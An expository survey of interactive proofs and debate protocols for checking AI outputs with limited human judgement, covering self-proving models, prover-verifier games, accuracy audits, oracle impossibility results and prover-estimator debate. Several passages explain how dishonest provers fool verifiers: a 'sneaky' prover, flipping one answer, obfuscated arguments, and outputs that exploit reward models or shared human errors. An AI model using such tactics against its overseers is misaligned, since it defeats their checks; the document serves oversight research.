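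Soundness is a property of the verifier, so it holds for every question and any trained network. Completeness covers only the honest prover, which a network learns to imitate from examples. The network may therefore succeed on most questions like those examples and fail on others. When it fails, the verifier rejects, and the user can ask again or try another model.

Amit and colleagues tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, it is 53. The model sends the multipliers 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides this difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

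A false claim always fails one of the two checks. For example, 51 fails because it does not divide 212. The number 1 divides both 212 and 159, but no whole-number multipliers can produce it, because every whole-number combination of the two is a multiple of 53. The soundness error is zero and the verifier asks no questions, so the multipliers are a certificate, like those for linear programs.

### Two ways to train the prover

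In transcript learning, the model trains on records of conversations that the verifier accepted. Each training step raises the probabilities the model gives to the prover's tokens in the record, which makes it more likely to reproduce an accepted conversation exactly. The probability of doing so is a lower bound on verifiability, since other proofs may be valid too. For 212 and 159, for example, the multipliers −2 and 3 also work.

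Doubly-efficient proofs are a convenient source of records because running the honest prover produces them. For some other problems, one can start from the solution. For example, it is generally hard to find the prime factors of p − 1 for a large prime p, but one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns in how the examples were constructed instead of a general method.

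A theorem shows that transcript learning reaches a verifiability of 1 − ε with on the order of C²/ε² records, where C is the number of tokens the prover sends. By this bound, a proof one tenth as long needs one hundredth as many records. However, the theorem assumes that training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, which is not true of neural networks in general.

Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback does not by itself require transcripts. The model answers a question and exchanges messages with a copy of the verifier. If the verifier accepts, the training step raises the probabilities of everything the model wrote. Otherwise the model stays the same. Amit and colleagues prove that, on average, these steps follow the direction in which verifiability grows fastest. But a model that never gets the verifier to accept learns nothing this way, so they train it on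 transcripts first.

The experiments used a small language model with 6.3 million weights and numbers up to 10,000. The table gives the results for 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

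The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, which finds the divisor and the multipliers by repeated division. Training with these steps took about 75 minutes per run, while the run with verifier feedback took over a month on the same machine. The models could also prove answers for pairs that need more steps than the training records contained, so they did more than copy out the algorithm.

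Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train language models, as an implementation of their feedback method. The two are similar in how they train the model. But if the reward comes from comparing answers with an answer key, a user with a new question gets no proof and has no key to check the answer against, even if training has made the model more accurate.

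### Finding an answer and proving it

The experiment shows that a model can find correct answers far more often than it can prove them. For common divisors, an ordinary program can supply the proofs, because Euclid's algorithm computes the multipliers quickly. Likewise, whenever a problem has a doubly-efficient proof, the model can give the answer and a separate program can act as the honest prover.

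That program may take much longer than the model. Suppose a model correctly guesses within a second that a network of 1,024 points has no clique of four. The sum-check prover still needs about 18 minutes, because the guess does not help it compute its messages. If a network has such a clique, a model that finds the clique can prove it exists by naming the four points.

Even a model that only answers yes or no can help a user find those points. The user removes one point and asks whether the rest of the network still contains a clique of four. If the answer is yes, the user leaves the point out. Otherwise, the user puts it back. After 1,024 questions, only the four points of one clique remain. A model that is wrong 0.2% of the time would probably make at least one mistake, but the user would notice when checking the remaining points.

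Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser showed in 1994 that, under a complexity assumption, some NP problems have answers that are harder to prove interactively than to find. Chen and colleagues point out another limit, that self-proving models are meant for computations that already have interactive proofs.

### When the verifier is a neural network

For many tasks, such as checking whether a program does what someone asked for in ordinary language, nobody can write the verifier by hand. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks as both prover and verifier. These groups have either proved soundness only under idealised conditions or only observed that a trained verifier is hard to fool.

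Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021. The prover sends one message, the verifier decides, and both learn from the outcome. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) explain that Anil and colleagues linked valid proof systems to the game's equilibria, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, but proved this only for restricted types of strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day show that without the restrictions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium. Soundness was therefore observed but not proved for the small networks that Anil and colleagues trained.

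In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used such a game to make language models' solutions to school mathematics problems easier for people to follow. They trained a helpful prover to write correct solutions that convince a smaller verifier, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that also convince it. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to fool. These results come from the provers that Kirchner and colleagues trained and give no bound for other provers.

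Hammond and Adam-Day's own game allows many rounds of messages. The verifier tries to minimise its worst-case error over all inputs, not its average error, and the prover tries to make the verifier accept every input. They prove that a prover and verifier form a valid interactive proof exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium of the game in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover then responds as well as it can.

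This theorem proves soundness at the equilibrium, which training may not reach. The worst error is also hard to estimate from a limited set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which good average performance on the examples is enough, but acknowledge that these conditions do not always hold. Another option is to train an additional network to search for inputs on which the verifier fails.

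If a trained verifier rejects all 10,000 wrong answers in a test, one can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 0.03% of wrong answers from the same source. This bound does not apply to other sources, such as a stronger prover that can search for the few wrong answers the verifier accepts.

### Proving that a trained model is good enough

A user may also want a proof about a model as a whole. For example, a hospital that pays a company to train a model for diagnosis may want to know whether a similar model could do much better. A proof that the company carried out the training correctly would not show this, because the data may have been poor or the training may have got stuck at a poor solution.

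*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. A prover and a verifier agree on a class of rules that predict a yes/no label. The prover proposes a rule and must show that its error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in the class. Both can draw labelled examples from the same source.

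The verifier can estimate the proposed rule's error rate to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² examples, however large the class is. This estimate is enough if the verifier already knows that some rule in the class makes no errors. Otherwise, an error rate of 15% could be close to the best in the class or far from it, so the prover has to show that no other rule in the class does much better.

Suppose the rules are cutoffs on a blood test, and everyone at or above the cutoff counts as ill. The prover proposes a cutoff of 50. It states that 15% of all patients are ill with a reading below 50 and another 15% are healthy with a reading of 50 or more, so this cutoff misclassifies 30% of patients. Any higher cutoff still misclassifies all the ill patients below 50, and any lower cutoff still misclassifies all the healthy patients at 50 or above. Every cutoff therefore misclassifies at least 15%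 of patients, and the proposed one has at most twice the lowest possible error rate.

The verifier can check the two percentages with a small sample. If the rule has d separate cutoffs, such as one for each of d groups of patients, the prover sends two percentages for each group. The verifier uses a statistical test that compares all the probabilities with the claimed values at once, without estimating each one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about √d examples, while learning such a rule takes about d, even if the learned rule is allowed twice the lowest error rate. For d = 10,000, that is on the order of 100 examples instead of 10,000.

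Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples, so the verifier can save at most a factor of about √d. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class for which verifying takes about as many examples as learning.

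Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, matched the lower bound on the number of examples a verifier needs for rules that give a positive label to everything within k separate intervals. Their verifier needs on the order of √k/ε² examples, down from √k/ε^2.5, which is about ten times fewer for ε = 0.01. But they assume the honest prover has a complete description of the data source, which a real company would not have. They suspect doubly-efficient versions exist for these rules, but did not construct any.

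The verifier may also be able to use data that is easier to collect. Some rules seem hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn if one can choose inputs and ask for their labels, which may require new experiments. In another protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover obtains these labels for the verifier. The verifier's questions include some inputs whose labels it already has from its own random examples. The prover cannot tell which inputs these are, so it risks getting caught whenever it gives a false label. The protocol assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and it works for a broad class of rules that includes decision trees.

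### Checking a claimed accuracy

A claim about a large neural network's accuracy is easier to check than a claim that no similar network would do better. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how a model's owner can do most of the work of checking its accuracy, even when the auditor does not trust the owner. For the auditor to detect a claim that is off by g, the owner scores on the order of 1/g² replies from the model, and the auditor scores only about 1/g.

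Suppose the owner claims that a model answers 72% of questions correctly, when the true figure is 70%. The auditor picks 10,000 questions at random, and the owner sends a score for every reply. To reach 72%, the owner has to mark about 200 wrong replies as right. The auditor then rescores 150 random replies and has about a 5% chance of missing all the false scores. Without the owner's help, the auditor would have to score about 5,600 replies to tell 70% from 72% with similar reliability.

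If the questions have to come from real users, the auditor still needs to collect on the order of 1/g² of them. With a public program that generates questions, the auditor needs only about 1/g, but the result may not hold for real users. In both cases, the owner must not change the model after seeing the questions.

The scores can also come from people, and the owner's raters may disagree with the auditor's even if everyone is honest. Couteau and colleagues' protocol still works as long as g is more than twice the average disagreement. If the raters disagree on 3% of replies, the auditor can only detect claims that are off by more than six percentage points.

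## Human judgement as an oracle, and why the standard proofs fail with it

Nobody can write a program that decides whether a contract clause is acceptable, because that depends on how lawyers, and in the worst case a judge, interpret it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses contracts as its main example. To train a language model to draft them, developers need a judgement on each complete draft. Each draft needs a close reading because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read every draft that closely would be far too expensive.

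### Contract review as a computation

A simple program could carry out the whole review except for the judgements, which have to come from people. It would split the draft into clauses, ask people whether each one is acceptable, and approve the draft if every answer is yes.

Theorists model these answers as an oracle, a function O that takes a question written as a string of bits and returns an answer in one step. Anyone can query O, but nobody can see how it arrives at its answers. A computation that queries O is called oracle-aided. In a circuit, an oracle gate receives the bits of the question on its input wires and outputs the answer.

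An oracle can also stand for a search engine, a sensor or an experiment. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and outputs one bit for each law to indicate whether the company broke it.

Both the prover and the verifier can query O. The prover is an AI model that has learned a lot about how people answer, so in practice its query is a prediction of what a person would say. The verifier's query is a question to a human rater, and only these queries count as human work. Reviewing 1,000 clauses directly takes 1,000 human answers, whereas a useful proof would need perhaps ten. A doubly-efficient proof for an oracle-aided computation therefore has to meet the usual time limits and also let the verifier make far fewer queries than the computation does.

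### Points where a person has no answer

Suppose a contract has four clauses, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, and O(x, y) is 1 if a lawyer would reject the clause with digits x and y, and 0 otherwise. Only clause 01 is faulty, but the prover claims that the four values of O add up to 0. The low-degree extension of O is (1 − x)y. In the sum-check protocol, the dishonest prover sends the zero polynomial in both rounds. If the verifier's challenges are 2 and 3, the prover's final claim is that the extension is 0 at (2, 3). The true value is −3, so a verifier that could evaluate the extension would reject.

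But no clause is numbered (2, 3), so the verifier has nothing to show a lawyer. It can calculate the value at (2, 3) from the answers for all four clauses, but then it doesn't need the prover. If it asks the prover for the value instead, it cannot check the reply.

The GKR protocol has this problem at every oracle gate. An AND gate has the polynomial formula ab, which can also be evaluated at values such as 77. An oracle gate would need a similar formula for O, but O is defined only on bits, because questions to a person are texts stored as bits. There is a polynomial that agrees with O on every possible question, but for questions of 100 letters, or 800 bits, it depends on 2^800 answers. The written proofs behind Kilian's protocol normally require such formulas too.

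If the verifier could query the low-degree extension of O, the standard proof would work again. *Algebrization* (Aaronson and Wigderson, 2009) shows that IP = PSPACE still holds for every oracle under this condition. But one query to the extension can replace the whole review, however long the contract. When the extension has degree at most 1 in each variable, its value at the point where every variable is 1/2 is the average of all the answers. Modulo 101, 1/2 is 51, and the extension in the example is 76 at (51, 51). Multiplying by four gives 304, which leaves remainder 1, the number of faulty clauses. *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* (Chen, Chiesa and Spooner, 2022) describes another encoding of an oracle in which one query gives a sum that would otherwise take 2^m queries. A person could answer such a query only by judging all the clauses first.

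### The relativisation heuristic

A result relativises if it remains valid when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, holds that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues cite this view in *How to Avoid Debate* as a reason for their work. The argument has three premises:

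1. The verifier ultimately relies on human judgement.
2. We can ask people questions, but we have no circuit for a person and cannot extend a person's answers to other points of a field.
3. We don't know which function human answers follow or what future AI systems will be able to do, so a guarantee should hold for any oracle.

The first premise is false for tasks with a formal verifier, such as computing greatest common divisors, the task Amit and colleagues used, and the team exempts these tasks.

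The second premise is true of people but not of models of people. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts human ratings, and a neural network is a circuit. The systems for proving inference could show that a particular reward model gave a contract a high rating, but not that a person would approve it. A dishonest prover could look for drafts that the model rates highly but a person would reject.

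The third premise is stronger than necessary. People's answers follow one particular function, and a proof might use some property of it that most functions lack. Results about random oracles can also be a poor guide to what is possible without them. Charles Bennett and John Gill conjectured that relationships between complexity classes that hold for almost all oracles also hold without an oracle. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gives a counterexample, since IP and PSPACE are equal without an oracle but differ for almost every oracle. A method that does not relativise could therefore still work for human judgement, but its designers would have to say which property of human judgement it uses.

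The team calls its rule a heuristic and admits that it has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. It would welcome an exception, because techniques that do not relativise are often more powerful. It also regards relativisation as necessary but not sufficient, because one shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not of machine intuition. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) adds a second oracle for questions that an AI system can answer and people cannot.

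### The exclusive-or of many answers

The sum-check protocol fails here, and for some computations no cleverer protocol can work either. One is the exclusive-or of a list of bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the answers to ℓ questions are independent fair coin tosses, and the prover claims a value for their exclusive-or. Consider any protocol in which the honest prover always convinces the verifier and the verifier makes at most q queries.

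A prover can cheat by changing one answer. It looks up all ℓ answers, picks a position at random, flips that bit in its own list, and runs the honest prover's program on the altered list. If the true answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and it flips the third, the list becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The exclusive-or changes from 1 to 0, so the prover now argues for a false claim.

The verifier still gets true answers from the oracle. Unless it asks the question whose answer the prover flipped, it sees exactly what it would see in an honest conversation about the altered list, and it accepts. The altered list is also a series of fair coin tosses, and it gives no clue about which position the prover flipped. The verifier's questions therefore include that position with probability at most q/ℓ, and the false claim succeeds with probability at least 1 − q/ℓ. To get the soundness error down to 1/3, the verifier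 needs

q ≥ 2ℓ/3.

For 1,000 questions, that means at least 667 queries. A verifier that makes only ten queries accepts the false claim at least 99% of the time.

More rounds, longer messages or more computing time for the verifier would not change this, because the argument depends only on the number of queries. Repeating the protocol does not help, since q includes the queries from every run. Cryptography does not help either, because the dishonest prover looks up ℓ answers and then does the same work as the honest one, so any limit on computing time that stopped it would normally stop the honest prover too.

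The same reasoning explains why IP = PSPACE fails with a random oracle. A program can go through all 2^n questions of n bits one at a time and compute the exclusive-or of the answers with very little memory. A verifier that makes only polynomially many queries would almost never notice if one answer were altered. Chang and colleagues extended their result to proofs with several provers. They also found a version of IP that equals PSPACE for every oracle, in which the verifier only has to accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2. The gap between these probabilities can be so small that no feasible number of repetitions would reveal it.

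### The theorem of 2025

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves a general theorem of this kind in the random oracle model (ROM). For every running time t, there are problems that a program with a random oracle can solve in about t steps, but for which the number of queries the verifier makes must grow in proportion to t. The theorem covers protocols with any number of rounds, even those that only have to be sound against provers that run in polynomial time. It also allows the honest prover to fail a third of the time, and in that case the simple count above still gives q ≥ ℓ/3.

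In 2020 Alessandro Chiesa and Siqi Liu ruled out efficient written proofs for computations with a random oracle. Their result did not cover arguments, because a misleading written proof may exist even if no prover can find it in time. Barbara and colleagues extended the result to arguments with a cheating strategy like the one above, which needs little more time than the honest prover does.

The second part of the theorem concerns claims with certificates. Suppose the prover claims there is a text of t bits for which the oracle answers "no objection" to each of t questions. Without an oracle, a SNARG could replace a long certificate with a short message. With a random oracle, the prover's messages must grow in proportion to t, even if the verifier can make polynomially many queries. This is because short messages cannot direct the verifier to enough of the possible texts. For t = 100, a 50-bit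 message has 2^50 possible values. If the verifier makes about a million queries for each, its queries cover at most 2^70 of the 2^100 texts, or about one in a billion.

### Is a person like a random oracle?

Chen and colleagues say the impossibility arises because the oracle in the example is random and the output depends on every answer being correct. Human answers are not random in the way coin tosses are, and lawyers do not judge a contract by taking the exclusive-or of a set of answers.

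A similar example needs no randomness. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all its 1,000 clauses are, and one clause is bad. The prover behaves as it would for a flawless contract. If the verifier cannot tell from the text which clause a lawyer would reject, it can ask the lawyer about ten clauses and will find the bad one with a probability of at most 1%. Nearly all the lawyer's answers would be the same, so they are easy to predict, but a single answer still decides whether the contract is acceptable. A fast program that flags suspicious clauses could help the verifier, unless the prover knows the program and can write a bad clause that it misses.

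The impossibility therefore applies to some realistic tasks, but not to every protocol or computation. A second prover could point out the bad clause. A single prover may be enough if a few wrong answers cannot change the result or if the oracle has a suitable structure.

The model also assumes that a task splits into steps that people can judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving defend this with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that any computation can be translated into any other reasonable form with only a polynomial increase in steps. If human thought and an AI system's work are both computations, the system's work should have a version that people can follow. They concede that this version may be far too long. For example, if the translation squares the number of steps, a million steps by the AI system become a trillion for people to judge.

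The honest prover also has to predict human answers correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate how accurately AI systems can do this. An AI system that predicts 99.9% of answers correctly makes about ten mistakes in 10,000 questions. A strict verifier that finds one of them may reject a correct result, which violates completeness.

### Answers that vary and errors that people share

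People disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. We can model this with an oracle that says yes with some probability. Asking more people helps if their mistakes are independent. For example, if each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority of 21 raters is right about 97% of the time.

But small differences in many answers can add up. If a contract needs approval for each of 1,000 clauses, and each clause is approved with probability 0.999, the whole contract passes about 37% of the time. At 0.998 per clause, it passes about 14% of the time. A prover that is off by a tenth of a percentage point on each answer could therefore be off by 23 points on the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this sensitivity by requiring that the probability of the final output change by less than K times the largest change in the probability of any answer. In this example,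 K would have to be more than 230.

Asking more people makes the majority answer less reliable when they share a misconception. If each rater is wrong 70% of the time on some question, a majority vote of 21 raters is wrong about 97% of the time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes assuming instead that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, with no knowledge of which ones.

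Whether this assumption holds depends on where the questions come from. Suppose lawyers misjudge 1% of the clauses they normally see. A model that learns which clauses these are could fill a contract with them, and the lawyers would then misjudge nearly every clause. Irving therefore distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained models produce, and warns that a low error rate on the first kind does not guarantee safety.

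The error rate ε is also hard to measure. A commenter on Irving's post asks how anyone could determine it when many questions have no known correct answers. One reply suggests estimating it by having teams of experts spend much longer on some questions. This would reveal mistakes caused by haste or lack of knowledge, but probably not mistakes that the experts share.

Such mistakes may be common in AI safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this research includes many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They therefore expect errors to go undetected even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. They also point out that existing oversight protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten favourable reviews are little more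 evidence than one if all the reviewers rely on the same mistaken assumption.

There is some experimental evidence that human evaluators may become less useful as models improve. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols appeared to succeed. They found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models become more capable.

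### Approval and truth

Even a perfect proof for an oracle-aided computation would show only what the computation outputs when people answer the oracle queries. If lawyers would approve a clause with a hidden loophole, then "acceptable" is the correct output, and an honest prover would argue for it.

Brown-Cohen and Irving mention the case of Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office but drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and passed these laws did not realise how much power they were granting. If the oracle represents what those legislators would have said on reading the bills, a proof that they would approve proves a true statement. To catch the problem, the computation would have to query the oracle with different questions, such as what each phrase would allow its author to do, and the people answering would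 have to know enough to answer correctly.

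## Debate between two provers

A verifier with a single prover needs about 700,000 queries to check the exclusive-or of 2²⁰ random oracle answers, because it cannot tell which answer the prover changed. If a second prover also knows the answers, the verifier needs only one query.

Suppose Alice claims that the exclusive-or of these 1,048,576 answers is 1, and Bob claims that it is 0. Alice states the exclusive-or of each half of the list, and the verifier checks that the two values combine to 1. If Alice's original claim is false, at least one of the two values is also false, and Bob names a half with a false value. Alice splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, a single question remains. The verifier puts it to the oracle, and Alice wins if the oracle's answer matches the one she claimed.

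If the original claim is true, Alice can win by giving true values throughout, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, Bob can win by always choosing a half with a false value. Either prover only needs to look up the answers once and combine them to play this way, which takes about two million steps.

### The original proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI models on such contests. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. If the question is where to go on holiday, one model, Alice, might suggest Alaska and the other, Bob, might suggest Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line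 of objections instead of comparing everything about the two places.

Irving and colleagues studied what such debates can decide by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. If only Alice speaks, the judge can check NP certificates. Each further statement lets the judge decide harder problems, and debates with polynomially many statements can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. This result, DEBATE = PSPACE, assumes that both sides play optimally.

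The proof can apply the same halving method to the steps of a program, as in delegation to several servers. A program with 1,000 bits of memory may run for about 2^1000 steps. If Alice repeatedly gives the program's state at the midpoint of the disputed part, about 1,000 rounds narrow the dispute to one step, which the judge carries out. If that step is an oracle query, the judge makes the query, so the result relativises. Unlike the proof of IP = PSPACE, this proof never needs the oracle's value at points that are not valid queries.

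However, the provers need unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2^n. For n = 200, the judge needs only about 200 rounds of additions and one primality test. But Alice has to know the exact count, and Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. The best method they cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^100 here. An honest prover may therefore be unable to find the right numbers, even though a dishonest one can make up numbers instantly.

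### Debate with efficient provers

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits the honest prover's work. An honest Alice must be able to win in polynomial time if the claim is true, and an honest Bob must be able to do so if it is false, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The verifier should run in time close to the length of the input and of one oracle query, and should make few queries, ideally a fixed number.

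The table gives their main results, up to constant factors, for a computation with T steps and S bits of memory, where each question to the oracle has b bits.

| Setting | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Verifier's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed answers, with cross-examination | T log T | b log T | constant |
| Random answers, with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + b log T | K² |

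The first row uses the halving method. For a program that uses one megabyte of memory and runs for a billion steps, S log T is about 250 million, while the factor S² in the single-prover batch protocol is about 70 trillion.

In cross-examination, the parties can question separate copies of Alice or Bob that cannot communicate with one another. With language models, they can do this by removing the earlier messages from the copy's input. The verifier may also read only selected parts of the debate. Alice writes down every step of the computation, Bob identifies one step as wrong, and the verifier checks that step using the few entries it depends on, so the verifier's work no longer depends on how much memory the program uses.

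*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to read in such debates. For a circuit with s gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. With a billion gates, Bob needs 30 bits to name a gate, and the judge then reads Alice's values for the gate's output and its two inputs, 33 bits in total. The paper also proves that about log n bits suffice for everything that debates of polynomial length can decide, but this result again allows provers of unlimited power.

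### When people's answers vary

In the third row of the table, the oracle answers yes with some probability, and K is the earlier limit on how sensitive the result may be to these probabilities. For each step t of the computation, the debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Alice and Bob each ask a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p.
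3. Bob can object to p, which ends the debate. The verifier then puts the disputed question to many people and decides for Alice if the share who say yes is close enough to p.

If Bob never objects, the verifier accepts the last bit as the output. Neither prover alone can influence the random choices, because the sum is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, the raters need to judge only that study.

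An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if the claim is true, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 if the claim is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes errors less likely.

The number of human answers does not depend on T, but with the constants in the published protocol, the verifier needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question even when K = 1. (The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised in Lean has different constants.) The protocol saves queries only if K is much smaller than √T. In the earlier example of a contract whose 1,000 clauses all need approval, K is more than 230, so K² is over 50,000 and asking about every clause takes fewer queries.

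Another version of the protocol covers problems where Alice must first find a solution, such as a research plan. Alice presents the plan with a justification for each step, and the two provers then debate the computation that checks it. The bounds are nearly the same as before, but they do not include the time Alice takes to find the plan. If Alice cannot find a good plan, the debate does not show that none exists.

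All these protocols require Alice to write out an argument in which people could judge every step. If the argument is too long to write out, the debaters have to expand only the disputed parts, as in the original proposal.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Expanding only the disputed parts works if an honest Bob can tell which part is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), an account of debates with human participants, reported that this often fails. Dishonest debaters could construct "obfuscated arguments", which both sides knew to be wrong somewhere, although neither knew where.

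They use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For every prime p above 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. Similar tests work for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

Suppose N is the product of two large primes and Alice claims that it is prime. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but he would have to factor N to know which. If Bob guesses, he has a one in ten chance of picking the right range, and Alice then divides the chosen range into ten. After six rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the right range every time is one in a million.

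The judge cannot side with Bob just because he says there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano do not think the prime example itself would defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than following the proof that the test works. But they found arguments without such a difference for every physics question they studied.

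Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for defending a wrong answer. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true, asserts it, and repeats the process. After ten independent subclaims of this kind, there is a 99.9% probability that at least one is false, and assuming all ten makes the wrong answer easy to defend. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless they contain many flaws.

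### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely the answer is to be yes. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
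2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. These probabilities imply a new estimate for the current claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, Alice gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses points.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human answer replaces the new estimate. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if the answer agrees with a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

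In the prime example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that all are equally likely. He then gives each of Alice's subclaims a 90% chance of being true, and the claim that N is prime no chance. If Alice picks a range and splits it again, Bob gives each new subclaim a 99% chance. These estimates are consistent from one round to the next, so Alice gains nothing on average unless she knows where the factor is.

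But a dishonest Bob can use the same estimates when N is prime. Each subclaim is then certain to be true, so each estimate is off by only 0.1, yet together they imply that the true conclusion is certainly false. To rule this out, the completeness guarantee requires Alice's argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10.

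A majority vote can be more stable. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, Bob must overturn at least two of the eight. If he spreads this doubt evenly among them, each has a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 12 studies to be right has ρ = 12.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from round to round. Suppose ρ = 4 and Bob's estimate for a claim is off by 0.4. To hide this, Bob must misestimate at least one subclaim by 0.1 or more. An error of 0.1 in the next round carries the same penalty as an error of 0.4 in this one, and Alice can follow the error through later rounds until Bob's estimates become inconsistent or conflict with the human answer.

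If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and the argument is stable, honesty therefore earns Alice an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points over d rounds, whatever Bob does. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits Alice's average to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions Alice answers correctly, plus a small error η. This limit holds even if the argument is unstable. An unstable argument may therefore fail even when it is correct, but Alice cannot gain by using one dishonestly.

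An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

### What the estimator needs

Bob's computing effort is comparable to Alice's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, only when the number of subclaims, q, is small and fixed. The bound on the size of Bob's circuit contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for 12. The bound also grows with 1/η², and the guarantee is meaningful only if η is smaller than Alice's honest reward. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that reward is 1/4,096, which adds a factor of more than 16.7 million.

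Stability also affects how many debates training needs. With ρ = 4 and five rounds of 12 subclaims, about 1,000 debates are enough, ignoring constants, to see a useful difference between honest and dishonest answers. If Bob had to pick subclaims at random, training would need about 250,000 debates.

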